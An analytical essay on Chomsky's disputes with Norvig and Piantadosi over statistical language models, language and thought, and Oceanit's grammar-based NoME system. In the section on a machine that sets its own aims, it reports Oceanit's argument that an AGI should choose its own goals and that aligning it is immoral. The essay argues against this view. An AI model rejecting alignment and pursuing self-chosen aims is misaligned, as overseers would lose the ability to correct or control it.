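In the interview with Katz, Chomsky used arithmetic to illustrate his distinction between competence and performance. Peano's axioms, a short list of basic truths about whole numbers, determine the answer to every sum, but they contain no procedure for adding. A child who adds 7 and 6 by first making 10 is using one of several possible procedures. Likewise, he said, it makes sense to ask for an algorithm only for how speakers use their knowledge of language, not for the knowledge itself. By this standard, a program that produces fluent sentences is at most a theory of performance.

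Norvig objects that Chomsky excludes the facts of language use from linguistics. He quotes a passage from *Aspects* in which Chomsky says that observed use "surely cannot constitute the subject-matter of linguistics", and comments that he cannot imagine Laplace saying this about observations of the planets. The comparison is not quite fair, because Chomsky allows in the same passage that observed use may provide evidence, and Laplace was studying how the planets move, with his observations as evidence. Norvig's complaint about linguists who rely on their own intuitions is stronger, because judging a sentence is also behaviour, and memory, fatigue and a favourite theory can distort it.

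### Bees and falling leaves

At a symposium for MIT's 150th anniversary in 2011, the psychologist Steven Pinker asked Chomsky about the turn to statistics in AI and cognitive science. According to the transcript, *Keynote Panel*, Chomsky began by conceding that he knew of some successes, and said they all combined statistics with known properties of language.

Chomsky's example was how children find words in a stream of speech. In 1955 he had suggested that a word ends where the next sound becomes hard to predict. After "eleph" a listener can guess the rest, but almost anything can follow "elephant". The linguist Charles Yang later showed that in English this method finds syllables instead of words. It works much better with the added constraint that each word has one main stress.

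Chomsky said that statistical work which ignores the structure of language succeeds only in an odd sense, by "approximating unanalyzed data". He compared this to filming bees swarming and using the films to predict the next swarm better than bee scientists can. The scientists wouldn't care, he said, because they are trying to do something else. Someone could also film the leaves blowing outside his office window and predict their movements better than anyone in the physics department. He said physicists instead study balls rolling down frictionless planes, which do not exist, because that is how they find the principles.

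Speaking to Katz the following year, Chomsky applied this to language. With more data and better statistics, he said, one can approximate everything in the archives of *The Wall Street Journal* ever more closely, "but you learn nothing about the language". He did not object to probability theory itself, and he allowed that the new methods might be effective engineering. He also did not recommend returning to the older AI, which used logic and explicit rules. He had been "very skeptical" of it from the start because its builders were trying to reproduce abilities that nobody yet understood, and he did not think a complicated machine could substitute for that understanding.

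Bee science was a poor example for Chomsky to choose. In *Straw men and Bee Science* (2011), Mark Liberman, a linguist who had studied under Chomsky, distinguishes Chomsky's view of the goals of science from his view of its methods. Liberman agrees that scientists mainly want explanations, but he shows that bee scientists got theirs partly by watching bees in the open. Karl von Frisch, who won a Nobel Prize for this work, took up the subject because a scientist with elaborate laboratory apparatus had declared bees colour-blind, which seemed absurd to anyone who had watched them among flowers. His student Martin Lindauer recorded how a single bee spent the 25 days of its life. According to Liberman, the problem with bee science in those years was too few observations.

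A reader of Liberman's post added that Kepler worked out the laws of planetary motion from Tycho Brahe's records, and that Newton explained them only later. Bee scientists have also run the contrived experiments that Chomsky admires, such as the one with bees that had never seen the morning sun. Large collections of data can evidently lead to explanations, but this does not refute Chomsky's remaining point that a good prediction is not yet an explanation.

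### Norvig's reply

Norvig's essay is a response to the 2011 remarks. He agrees that useful products are not the measure of science, but he takes engineering success as evidence, though not proof, that a model has got something right. He had spent about 14 years trying to make language models work with logical rules before he changed sides, and he saw nobody moving in the other direction. To show that "limited success" was the wrong description, Norvig went through the main language tasks of the time:

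| Task | Norvig's count |
|---|---|
| Web search | All major search engines learn from data and use probabilities |
| Speech recognition | All major systems do the same |
| Machine translation | All top competitors use statistics. Of 4,000 language pairs, a statistical system is clearly best for all but Japanese–English, where a part-rule-based system roughly ties |
| Question answering | All systems use some statistics, and IBM's Watson uses them throughout |
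| Choosing between senses of a word | All top competitors use statistics, some with added rules |
| Working out what "she" or "it" refers to | Most systems are statistical, but one that is mostly rule-based does equally well |
| Labelling nouns, verbs and so on | Most systems are statistical, and one successful hybrid learns strict rules from data |
| Parsing | Almost all of the most successful systems are statistical |

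The counts settle the engineering question as of 2011, but they do not address Chomsky's main complaint, because he had already said that statistical methods can predict well.

Norvig replies that scientists have always valued accurate description as well as insight. He looked through the then-current issues of *Science* and *Cell* and the 2010 Nobel Prizes in science, and judged every item to be more about accuracy than insight. This is weak evidence, as he partly admits, because he judged the items himself and found some theory in all of them.

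His examples from physics are better. The ideal gas law, P = NkT/V, gives the pressure of a gas from the number of molecules, the temperature and the volume. It is a statistical summary that ignores what each molecule is doing, yet physicists learn something from it. Even Newton's law of gravitation contains a constant estimated from measurements.

Norvig also tests the spelling rule "I before E except after C" on a trillion words of text. "I before E" alone is right 79% of the time. Adding "except after C" lowers this to 75%, because of words like "science" and "society". A table of all four-letter sequences would be far more accurate, but Norvig concedes that we would learn little from it about how spelling works.

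Another of Norvig's examples helps Chomsky more than Norvig seems to intend. When *n* justices of the US Supreme Court all shake hands, there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 handshakes. A table for 0 to 9 justices gives the same answers, so Norvig says that the two express the same theory and that we prefer the formula for other reasons. But if Congress added a tenth justice, the formula would give 45 and the table would have no answer. A linguist who looks for principles wants a theory that, like the formula, covers new cases.

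Norvig took the "two cultures" of his title from a 2001 paper by the statistician Leo Breiman. In the data-modelling culture, which Breiman thought included 98% of statisticians, researchers assume that a fairly simple process produced the data and estimate its parameters. In the algorithmic culture, researchers look for any function that predicts new data well, however complicated, and do not expect its form to match the process in nature. Norvig thinks that Chomsky's real objection is to the algorithmic culture. Breiman defended that culture by arguing that conclusions drawn from a simple model are about the model, and may be false if the model fits nature badly.

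Norvig argues that Chomsky's explanation of dropped pronouns is too simple to fit the facts. Spanish speakers can say "Tengo hambre", literally "have hunger", without a word for "I". In the 1980s Chomsky explained this with an inborn switch that is on in Spanish and off in English. But English speakers also drop pronouns, as in "Hope you're well".

Martin Kay, a computational linguist, offered a different explanation of why statistics work so well. *Norvig channels Shannon contra Chomsky* (2011), another of Liberman's posts, quotes Kay's 2005 speech on the subject. Kay said that a program with a good grammar often finds many possible analyses of one sentence, and that choosing among them takes knowledge of the world. Statistics about neighbouring words substitute for that knowledge, so he called them an "ignorance model". If Kay is right, statistical systems could win every competition in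 Norvig's table even if language itself is not statistical. His point also implies that even a perfect grammar would not enable a program to choose the right analysis, which is a problem for anyone who hopes to build an AI from grammar.

Much of the disagreement between Chomsky and Norvig comes from their different uses of "statistical model". Chomsky was attacking analysis that ignores the structure of language. Norvig uses the term for anything fitted to data, including Newton's law, and he agrees that chains of words cannot model all of language. He wants a probabilistic model that covers syntax, meaning and context. When Norvig quotes Chomsky's answer to Pinker, he leaves out the part about combining statistics with properties of language, which is where their views are closest.

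Chomsky also starts with the speaker, while Norvig starts with the listener. Norvig suggests that probability seemed unnecessary to Chomsky because he asks what speakers know, and a speaker already knows what he or she means. A listener has to work out what the speaker probably meant from a noisy, ambiguous signal. Chomsky could accept this as an account of how people use their knowledge of language. He and Norvig still disagree about whether that knowledge itself contains probabilities, and about how much messiness in language a good theory may ignore.

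### *The False Promise of ChatGPT*

Chomsky wrote his 2023 essay with Ian Roberts, a linguist at Cambridge, and Jeffrey Watumull, director of artificial intelligence at Oceanit. In 1957 Chomsky had argued that statistical models could not make a distinction that every speaker makes. In the 2023 essay, he and his colleagues objected that such models can learn too much. They wrote that programs like ChatGPT are "by design, unlimited" in what they can learn, and so cannot tell the possible from the impossible. If a learner could acquire any language, its success with English would not explain why human languages have the form they do.

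Statisticians face a version of this problem when they fit a curve with too many adjustable numbers, which can pass through any set of points but will usually predict the next one badly. To avoid this, they need the kind of bias that every learner needs, and Pereira adds that mathematicians can relate the strength of that bias to the amount of data required. He doubts that the bias has to be specific to language, since a general preference for simpler grammars might be enough. The design and training of a neural network also make some patterns easier to learn than others, so a network is not necessarily "unlimited" just because nobody wrote a grammar into it.

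An older form of the argument used a 1967 theorem by E. M. Gold. Gold imagined a learner who hears sentences from an unknown language and has to work out exactly which language it is. He proved that no strategy is certain to succeed if the candidates include every language that a phrase-structure grammar can describe. Norvig says that Chomsky and others took this to mean that children need an innate language organ. He replies that children do not face Gold's task, and that in 1969 J. J. Horning proved that a learner can identify probabilistic phrase-structure grammars to within any margin of error. Norvig accepts that people have some inborn ability to learn language, but denies that the theorem shows what it is.

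Besides ruling out real understanding, Chomsky and colleagues made four more specific predictions about programs of this kind:

- They learn languages that no human could acquire as easily as they learn human ones.
- They may well misunderstand "John is too stubborn to talk to".
- Their predictions will always be "superficial and dubious".
- Their makers will go on struggling to let them say new things while keeping them from saying objectionable ones.

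Experimenters have since tested the claim about impossible languages by training models on invented ones. "Superficial" is harder to test because the essay does not define it, though the word poorly describes models that now prove new theorems. The models' makers will probably struggle for some time, as the essay predicts, but this shows only that the engineering is hard. The conversation about Mars shows no more than that, since by the essay's own account ChatGPT avoided taking sides because its programmers had restricted it.

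The sentence about John, "John is too stubborn to talk to", is the most precise of the four. It means that John is too stubborn for other people to talk to him. In "John is too stubborn to talk to Bill", John is instead the one who won't talk. Chomsky and colleagues describe how a program might misread the shorter sentence by analogy. "John ate an apple" without its object becomes "John ate", which means that John ate something or other, so the program might conclude that John won't talk to someone or other. A generative grammar avoids this mistake by putting a silent element after the final "to" and linking it with John, much as the unpronounced copy of "what" marks the thing written in "what you wrote".

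But a learner could choose a better analogy, such as "The soup is too hot to eat", which nobody takes to mean that the soup won't eat. The misreading also doesn't follow from the reason Chomsky and colleagues give, that the programs cannot explain the rules of English syntax, since most English speakers cannot explain them either and still understand the sentence. Chomsky and colleagues themselves write that children build their grammars unconsciously, while linguists have to reconstruct them with great labour.

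Anyone can test the prediction by asking a language model who is refusing to talk to whom. Chomsky and colleagues reported no such test, although ChatGPT had been public for over three months. A fair test of a later model needs new sentences, such as "The twins are too clever to argue with" and "The twins are too clever to argue with their aunt", because the model may have trained on discussions of the original. If it answers correctly, the prediction is wrong for that model. Finding out whether the model uses anything like the silent element would still require examining its internal workings.

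The essay also quotes the philosopher Karl Popper, who wrote that scientists look for "powerful and highly improbable theories". Chomsky and colleagues contrast this with programs that deal only in probabilities, but these are probabilities of different things. Popper meant that a bold theory rules out a great deal and so runs a high risk of being false, whereas a language model estimates how likely each word is to come next. After "Einstein explained gravity as the curvature of", the word "spacetime" is very probable, however unlikely the theory seemed when Einstein proposed it.

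In 2011 and 2012, Chomsky maintained that statistics could predict better than physics and still explain nothing. Even a language model that understood every sentence correctly would be consistent with that view, because his objection was about science. The 2023 essay he wrote with his co-authors departs from this position by arguing that programs without explanations would also predict badly. That is a claim about what machines can do, so the performance of later machines can refute it. The earlier objection doesn't support this claim, because Chomsky had accepted that statistics could predict well without explaining anything.

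Defenders of the essay have mostly relied on the scientific objection. One newspaper reader commented that ChatGPT had learned fluent English from examples alone, and that this should be impossible under Chomsky's theory. The psychologist Steven Piantadosi has argued at length that language models refute Chomsky's approach. Zwart (2023), in *Theoretical linguistics today*, replies to the newspaper reader that generative linguists aim to model human cognition, not to produce good text. This is a reasonable defence of linguistics, but it gives engineers no reason to expect language models to fail.

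Zwart's view of grammar is also discouraging for anyone who wants to build a mind from it. He compares syntactic trees to map coordinates, which help describe a landscape but are not part of it. If the trees only describe what speakers do, a machine that contained them would not necessarily work like a speaker's mind.

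## The argument that generative grammar leads to true AI

Unlike Zwart, Jeffrey Watumull of Oceanit treats grammar as a working part of the mind that engineers could try to copy. In *Rethinking universality*, Watumull and Chomsky (2020) wrote that systems such as neural networks "will never be genuinely intelligent". They contrasted these with programs that aim to think as people do, which they said are "based on generative grammars" and "are finally being built". They cited Oceanit's website in a footnote to this claim.

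This is probably as close as Chomsky has come in print to the construction claim. He and Watumull described what the programs were for, and did not say that any had succeeded. Their chapter and Oceanit's web pages together supply an argument with four premises:

1. General intelligence depends on linguistic competence.
2. Linguistic competence is a generative procedure, a finite set of rules that yields unlimited structures.
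3. Engineers can write that procedure down and run it on a computer.
4. A machine that runs it will think and explain as people do.

The claim that general intelligence "depends on" linguistic competence could mean that competence is necessary or that it is sufficient. Watumull and Chomsky claim only that it is necessary, since they write that linguistic competence establishes general intelligence "in concert with other mental faculties". A plan to build an intelligent machine from a grammar requires the stronger claim that competence is sufficient. Oceanit seems to mean this when it calls general intelligence a "function" of linguistic competence.

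### The case for language as the source of intelligence

The best case that true AI depends on generative grammar starts by comparing humans with other animals. Ian Roberts, whom Watumull and Chomsky quote at length, observes that chimpanzees share about 98% of their genes with us but show no interest in space travel. He suggests that a mutation gave human brains recursive syntax, the ability to put a phrase inside another phrase of the same kind, and that this also gave thought its unlimited range.

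The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, whom they also quote, described how recursion could help people think. Once people have described a thing, they can use that description as a single part of another description. "The bridge is unsafe" fits inside "Tom thinks the bridge is unsafe", which fits inside "Nobody told the driver that Tom thinks the bridge is unsafe". A mind without this ability might still fear the bridge, but it could not think about whether Tom's belief was right.

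In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull (2024) adds an argument about explanation that he takes from Karl Popper. A bird's alarm call expresses the bird's state and signals to other birds. A human sentence can also describe something, truly or falsely, and several sentences can form an argument, which is valid or invalid. Watumull thinks people create explanations by proposing descriptions and criticising them with arguments. If he is right, and if explanation is the mark of intelligence, then intelligence needs something with the structure of language.

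The comparison with chimpanzees is weaker than it looks, because people differ from chimpanzees in many ways besides syntax. Roberts himself calls the mutation a "plausible speculation". He also credits human success to our skill at "generating, storing and transmitting knowledge". A system of communication is for storing and transmitting knowledge, and nobody could design a spaceship without other people's results. The same facts therefore also fit the view that people can think without language and that language made them powerful by letting them share their thoughts.

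### Evidence from aphasia and brain imaging

*Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought* (Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson, 2024) defends the claim in its title with evidence of a double dissociation between language and thought. Some people lose most of their language and can still reason, while others speak fluently and reason poorly. The first group alone could be explained by a single shared system for which language is the harder task. Because both groups exist, the two abilities more likely rely on separate systems.

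The first group includes people with severe aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke. Some of them can barely produce or understand a sentence, yet can do arithmetic and solve logic problems. The second group includes some people with intellectual disabilities whose language is much better than their reasoning.

Brain imaging gives similar results in healthy people. Researchers locate a person's language areas by comparing brain activity during sentences with activity during strings of made-up words. When the same person does sums or logic puzzles, those areas respond weakly or not at all. Fedorenko told MIT News that the mechanisms for processing language are "not really engaged" in thinking.

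Some people speak well but reason badly, which suggests that linguistic competence would not be enough to make a machine built from a grammar intelligent. The linguist Kyle Mahowald told The New York Times (2024) that he suspected language models were starting to imitate the brain's language network but fell short on reasoning. If that network does not reason, a machine that copied it perfectly from a linguist's rules would also fall short on reasoning.

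Some evidence favours a closer link between language and reasoning. *Impaired reasoning and problem-solving in individuals with language impairment due to aphasia* (Baldo, Paulraj and colleagues, 2015) reports that people with more severe aphasia did worse on two tests that require no speech. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, a person has to work out whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the experimenter changes the rule without warning. In Raven's Matrices, the person picks the missing piece of a visual pattern.

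Perhaps people normally talk themselves through such problems. But a large stroke can damage both the language areas and neighbouring areas that the tests rely on, and a correlation across patients cannot distinguish between these explanations. A single patient with severe aphasia who reasons normally is better evidence on whether reasoning requires language. The philosopher Guy Dove argued in The New York Times that people can think without language, but that it can enhance complex thought, as when someone thinks about democracy by rehearsing conversations about it. This view fits both sets of results.

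Watumull's main reply to Fedorenko and colleagues uses Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance. He argues that their evidence concerns how people use language, and that people could still have knowledge of language when they fail to use it. As a comparison, he says that some people speak normally but cannot read, and others the reverse, yet humans cannot have evolved a separate faculty for reading.

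Some patients who neither speak nor understand language may still possess the whole grammar and think with it. But if this could be true of any such patient, no brain injury can count against the premise, and Watumull needs other evidence for it.

Watumull appeals to inner speech. Fedorenko and colleagues object that only some people report an inner voice. Watumull answers that the voice may be unconscious, and cites Popper on Bertrand Russell. Popper's own manuscripts were full of corrections, but Russell once showed him a manuscript with many uncorrected pages. Popper guessed that Russell had tried and rejected almost as many versions as he had, only faster and perhaps without noticing. Even if Popper was right about Russell's prose, unconscious trial and error in other kinds of thinking need not involve sentences.

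Watumull also uses "language" in a wider sense. He describes a Universal Generative Faculty, a set of procedures with no content of their own that can combine words, musical notes or numbers. Arithmetic then counts as language even in a person who has lost all words, so aphasia is no longer a problem for the premise. The idea has a precedent in the work of the neurologist Henry Head, who, according to *Is There a Causal Link between the Left Lateralization of Language*, thought that aphasia impaired the purposeful use of symbols in general.

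The wider definition makes the rest of the argument harder to support. Chomsky's evidence for inborn grammar, such as the question about eagles that fly, concerns sentences, not a general faculty that also handles numbers and music. Engineers also could not build that faculty from the grammars linguists have written, because those grammars describe languages such as English and Japanese rather than thought in general.

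### Turning the grammar into a program

Descartes thought that no machine could use language as people do, because a machine needs a separate part for each task and language has unlimited uses. In the 1930s Alan Turing showed that a single machine can carry out any computation if it has the right instructions. Watumull and Chomsky conclude that we need only posit a "neurobiological Turing machine", idealised as having unlimited memory, instead of the soul that the followers of Descartes posited.

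The safest of the four premises is that competence is some kind of generative procedure. People understand sentences they have never encountered, and a finite brain cannot store an infinite list. But the premise doesn't specify what kind of procedure it is. Portelance and Jasbi, for example, also count a trained neural network as a generative device.

Watumull and Chomsky also argue that the procedure could run outside a brain. If the Strong Minimalist Thesis is right, the basic properties of language follow from logic and economy, with little contribution from human biology. They therefore expect any intelligence at or above the human level, whether artificial or extraterrestrial, to combine symbols recursively.

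But the simpler Merge is, the less likely it is to be what computers lack. John McCarthy designed the programming language Lisp for AI research in 1958. One of its basic operations, *cons*, joins two items into a pair and can take its own output as input. The main difference from Merge is that *cons* puts the two items in order. AI researchers wrote programs in Lisp for decades, and the ability to nest pairs did not make those programs intelligent.

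A usable grammar also has to cover whatever differs from one language to another. Watumull and Chomsky show how a child, or a program, might settle some of this by answering yes-or-no questions, an approach they credit to Roberts. Their example is word order. The head of a phrase is its main word, such as "hit" in "hit the ball". English generally puts heads first, while Japanese puts them last, as in "the ball hit". The learner works through a list:

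1. Does the language have phrases with the head last? If not, stop: it is head-initial. If so, go to question 2.
2. Do all its phrases have the head last? If so, stop: it is head-final. If not, go to question 3.
3. Do phrases built around verbs have the head last? If so, stop: it is head-final in clauses only. If not, ask about a narrower group of phrases, and so on.

In this idealised form, the learner needs one question for English and two for Japanese. The learner never has to compare whole grammars and stops as soon as the answer is settled. Watumull and Chomsky argue that the preference for short, general answers then comes from efficient computation and needs no rule of its own in the genes. They admit that many challenges remain. One is that a learner can answer these questions only after dividing speech into phrases and finding their heads, which is a large part of learning a language.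 The learner also has to learn words and their meanings.

### Speech that fits a situation without being caused by it

Even a complete grammar of English would provide no reason to say one sentence rather than another. Chomsky has long regarded the choice of what to say as a separate problem, which he calls the creative aspect of language use.

In Chomsky's view, ordinary speech is unlimited in range and not controlled by any identifiable stimulus, yet it suits the situation. For example, a woman waiting for a bus in the rain might tell her friend, "My grandmother kept buckets under her kitchen window." The sentence may be new to both of them. The rain didn't force her to say it, and she could have talked about football or kept quiet, but her friend sees the connection at once. In his words, circumstances may "incite" or "incline" people to speak, but they do not compel them.

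In 1637 Descartes proposed a test for telling a person from a machine that looks human. He thought such a machine might utter words when touched, but could never arrange them to answer whatever people said to it, as even the least intelligent person can.

A 2026 paper, *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, distinguishes this creativity from productivity, the capacity to form new structures from a given set of elements and rules. Computability theory explains how a finite device can be productive, but not how people choose what to say. The paper argues that language models have become very productive without becoming creative in Chomsky's sense. One of its examples is an OpenAI model's disproof of Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The paper argues that the models' behaviour remains tied to identifiable stimuli even when they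 work as agents.

The same distinction counts against a machine built on grammar, because a generative grammar is a theory of productivity. To make the machine talk, its designers have to add a way of choosing a sentence. If the choice follows rules based on the situation and the machine's memory, these cause the sentence, and the machine is "impelled" to speak. If the choice is random, the situation has no influence, but the sentence will seldom be appropriate. Language models combine the two methods by drawing each word at random from the likely candidates. Their speech is varied and usually appropriate, but it still has an ordinary mechanical explanation, as would the speech of a machine built on grammar.

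One could reply that human speech is no different, and that its causes are merely too numerous to trace. *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’* answers that finding a cause only after someone has spoken explains nothing, the same complaint Chomsky made about Skinner. It adds that complexity alone does not explain why people's speech is appropriate.

Still, the failure to find a cause is not evidence that none exists. If a complicated internal state is enough to explain speech in people, it might also be enough in a machine, whether engineers wrote the state as rules or produced it by training. If it isn't enough, neither kind of program will be enough, so a grammar has no advantage over a neural network in this respect.

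Watumull and Chomsky claim that grammar explains language better than machine learning does. They borrow an idea from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who treats a theory as a computer program that calculates the observations. If the program is much shorter than the data, it captures a law in them. They argue that a grammar is a theory in this sense, while machine learning only approximates the data.

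But a statistical model can also compress data. If it gives the next word a probability of *p*, one can record that word in about log₂(1/*p*) bits. A word with a probability of 1/2 takes 1 bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 takes 10. The full description of a text then has the length

size of the model in bits + Σ log₂(1/*p*)

where the sum runs over all the words. A model that saves more bits through good predictions than it takes up has found regularities in the text by Chaitin's standard. A grammar that only separates possible sentences from impossible ones leaves out how likely each one is, so adding suitable probabilities would usually make it compress ordinary text better. Something other than compression would have to make a grammar explanatory and a language model not.

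### Chomsky on thinking machines

Chomsky has also doubted whether asking if machines think makes sense. In 1950 Turing called the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and proposed replacing it with a game in which a questioner exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to work out which is which. Chomsky has often cited Turing's remark with approval, and has compared the question to asking whether submarines swim, where the answer depends only on how we use the word "swim".

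Chomsky distinguishes Turing's game from Descartes's test, and regards the latter as ordinary science. Descartes believed that having a mind was a real property of a thing, and used language to test for it much as a chemist uses litmus paper to test for acid.

If Turing was right, what counts as "true AI" depends partly on how we choose to use words. One can still ask whether a machine works as the human mind does, and Watumull and Chomsky define the strong AI they favour as AI that does. By that definition, a neural network whose workings bear "no resemblance to human cognition" fails, however much it can do. Turing allowed in his 1950 paper that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do, although Watumull and Chomsky present human-style AI as his original vision.

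Chomsky's distinction between engineering and science is another reason for caution. In the interview with Katz, he recommended the approach of the neuroscientist David Marr, who described biological systems at three levels: the task the system performs, the procedure it uses, and the hardware that carries it out. A grammar belongs roughly at the level of the task, so engineers have to devise the procedure themselves. If their program worked well, psychologists would still have to find out whether people use the same procedure.

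In the same interview, Chomsky brought up the worm *C. elegans*. Biologists knew how its 300 or so neurons were connected but still could not predict what the worm would do. He thought they might be studying the wrong thing. He has not explained why a machine built on his grammar would do better than the early rule-based AI he distrusted, given that he considers the creative use of language largely unexplained.

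### Oceanit's NoME

Oceanit, which is based in Honolulu, also sells ordinary machine learning. It lists systems that predict aircraft failures and help ophthalmologists make diagnoses. It presents NoME as a different kind of AI from existing methods because NoME generates explanations instead of predictions.

Oceanit says NoME uses "Chomskyan linguistic theory and analogy algorithms" to answer questions and to show how it reached its answers. Oceanit does not specify which version of Chomsky's theory it uses, what the rules are, where NoME gets its knowledge of the world or how the analogies work. Analogy is a surprising choice, because Watumull and his co-authors blamed it for the misreading of "John is too stubborn to talk to". Analogies between phrase structures might avoid that mistake, but Oceanit does not describe such a method.

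Oceanit's *Creating Tony Stark’s JARVIS in the real world* compares NoME with the fictional assistant in the *Iron Man* films and adds several uses to those on its main page:

| Field | What Oceanit says NoME does or is for |
|---|---|
| Genetics | Explaining and predicting how RNA folds |
| Decision-making | Helping people in war games and scientific research |
| Computer security | Detecting malware, neutralising ransomware and predicting attacks |
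| Brain–computer interfaces | Providing the theory behind a new sensor of brain activity |
| Cancer | Helping to find what drives the disease and its resistance to treatment |
| COVID-19 | Playing a "pivotal role" in the fight against it |
| Dark matter | Helping physicists develop new theories |

Several of these uses need a different kind of explanation from the one the design provides. Tax software can explain a figure by listing every rule it applied to reach it. To explain why a tumour resists a drug, a system has to identify a cause in the tumour. A perfect record of the system's reasoning would not help if that reasoning started from false assumptions about cancer.

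Grammars are best suited to modeling RNA folding. RNA is a chain of four bases, A, C, G and U, and it folds because G tends to pair with C, and A with U. In GGGAAACCC, the first G can pair with the last C, the second G with the second-last C, and the third G with the first C, which leaves the As in a loop. The pairs nest as "if … then" and "either … or" do, so a phrase-structure rule such as S → G S C can produce them. Biologists have used such grammars since the 1990s, usually with probabilities estimated from known molecules. Programs that use these grammars do not need general intelligence, and they rely on statistical learning as well as on Chomsky's early work.

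Oceanit says that NoME operates "in collaboration with" the US Office of Naval Research and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, but mentions no contract, funding amount or findings. It also does not specify what NoME contributed against COVID-19. Oceanit's *Featured Products* credits its rapid COVID-19 test to a system with another name, TRIAD, which Oceanit also developed with the two agencies.

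Nobody appears to have published a test of NoME. Oceanit's descriptions include no benchmark scores or comparisons with other systems. Watumull himself wrote in October 2024 that only humans create explanatory knowledge, "pending the advent of human-style AI", which suggests that NoME could not yet explain cancer and dark matter as a person would. By then Oceanit had been working with Chomsky on NoME for about eight years, judging by its 2021 account of their collaboration.

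On 1 July 2025 the company's research arm, Oceanit Laboratories, obtained US patent 12,346,833, according to Patent Leaderboard's *Systems and methods for artificial intelligence—and machine learning-based evaluations and explanations* (2025). Patent Leaderboard lists the inventors as Chomsky, Watumull, Christopher Sullivan, Matthew Williams, Patrick K. Sullivan and Ken C. K. Cheung. The patent's title gives the invention's purpose, to evaluate and explain problems, but not its method. It mentions machine learning, which Oceanit says NoME is meant to "transcend", but not grammar or NoME.

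A US patent examiner decides whether an invention is new, useful and not obvious, and whether the inventors have described it well enough for a skilled person to make it. Examiners do not normally run a program or compare its answers with other programs' answers. The patent is therefore evidence that Oceanit had a method it wanted to protect, but not that the method works better than a language model or that it thinks.

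### A machine that sets its own aims

Oceanit also argues that an artificial general intelligence should set its own aims. A better one might choose not to play chess at all, whereas a better chess program simply plays better chess. Engineers design current systems to maximise or minimise some measure, which Oceanit regards as following orders. It claims that people have no such measure and can override even their inborn objectives.

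For this reason Oceanit calls it "immoral" to align such a machine, or make it act as people intend. The company compares alignment to forcing children to agree with us, and argues that moral progress would be impossible if we stopped children from thinking certain thoughts.

The safety objection is that a machine able to outthink people could adopt aims that harm them, and they might be unable to correct it. Linguistic competence does not determine what someone wants, since a murderer may understand a poison as well as a doctor does. Oceanit warns that language models in weapons could cause extinction because the models are unintelligent. An intelligent machine with aims that nobody chose could also be dangerous, because its intelligence would make it good at achieving them.

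The comparison with children leaves out several differences. Parents influence what their children value, and the law limits what people do without controlling what they think. Children also share most human needs, gain power slowly and cannot copy themselves. A machine begins with whatever its makers gave it, and even a procedure for inventing new aims needs some standard for preferring one aim to another. The makers therefore cannot avoid influencing its aims, though they can choose how carefully they do so.

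Oceanit's argument is stronger if the machine would be a person, because its makers would then have duties towards it. But they would have to consider those duties, and the danger to everyone else, before building it. Oceanit also advertises NoME for war games and computer security, where users would presumably expect it to pursue their aims.

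## The case for learning language without a built-in grammar

If a neural network can learn English grammar from text, engineers don't have to write the grammar into it, and Chomsky's argument that children are born with part of their grammar is weaker. In *Modern language models refute Chomsky's approach to language*, Piantadosi goes further and argues that a trained language model is itself a theory of grammar, and a better one than any in Chomsky's tradition.

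Piantadosi dismisses the kinds of structure that Chomsky thought language requires, because the models that succeeded were built without them. This reverses Chomsky's argument from 1968, when he dismissed computational methods because they could not produce those structures (Hao 2025).

### Language models as theories of grammar

Suppose a physicist does not know whether gravity weakens in proportion to distance or to the square of distance. One formula covers both possibilities:

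F = α × 1/r + (1 − α) × 1/r²

If α is 1, only the first term remains, and if α is 0, only the second. The physicist decides between the two theories by measuring the force at several distances and adjusting α to fit the measurements. The best fit is close to 0.

Piantadosi thinks that training a language model does the same on a vast scale. Different settings of the weights amount to different theories of the language, and training searches for a setting that makes the text probable. The result is hard to read, but he points out that the gravity formula can be hard to read too:

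F = (α × (r − 1) + 1) / log((eʳ)ʳ)

This version always gives the same force as the first because log((eʳ)ʳ) equals r², but nobody would recognise the two laws in it at a glance.

Kodner, Payne and Heinz object in *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) that the physicist already had both laws and used the measurements only to choose between them. They prefer a comparison with the three-body problem. No general formula gives the paths of three bodies that attract one another. Neural networks have begun to predict those paths well, but nobody regards such a network as a new theory of gravity. The comparison is partly fair, but physicists already know the law that their network approximates, whereas linguists have no complete grammar of English for a language model to approximate.

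Piantadosi also wants linguists to compare theories by how well they predict. Raw probabilities are no use for this. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, give the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. It assigns "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵. The ungrammatical string is about 64 times as probable because its words are more common. A better test changes only one word. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned agreement should give "are" a higher probability than "is".

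SyntaxGym is a public collection of grammar tests for language models. Piantadosi reports that a version of GPT-2 got nearly 90% of them right. The model's makers had not built in any of the principles that generative linguists called necessary, such as the rule that Merge joins exactly two items or the limits on what can move out of a phrase. Piantadosi also complains that supporters of Chomsky's Minimalist Program had not entered a grammar.

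He also denies that a learner has to work out which "is" to move to form "Is the man who is here tall?" That problem arises only if speakers form questions from statements. A model trained to predict text can learn questions directly and relate them to statements in some other way. Even without a movement rule, though, a learner still has to discover that "can" goes with "swim" in "Can eagles that fly swim?"

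Chomsky once objected that a child cannot learn 10⁹ parameter values in a childhood of 10⁸ seconds, or about three years. Piantadosi replies that a learner does not set parameters one at a time. A single sentence with its subject before its verb may shift millions of weights toward that order. He adds that the brain has about 80 billion neurons with thousands of connections each, far too many for the 3 billion letters of the human genome to specify individually. Chomsky's arithmetic would therefore count against brains as much as against neural networks.

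### What a model's success can prove

Kodner and colleagues argue that two systems can behave alike but work differently. A digital clock and a mechanical one may show the same time, and the way a jet flies doesn't explain how birds fly. Other critics, Rawski and Baumont, called Piantadosi's reasoning a fallacy, like concluding that a wet person has been swimming when they may only have been out in the rain.

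Piantadosi accepts that his argument is not a proof, but answers that few arguments in science are. A working steam engine, he says, does not prove thermodynamics but is a reason to believe it. He is right, but fluent text supports the view that people learn as networks do only to the extent that other kinds of learner would have been less likely to produce it.

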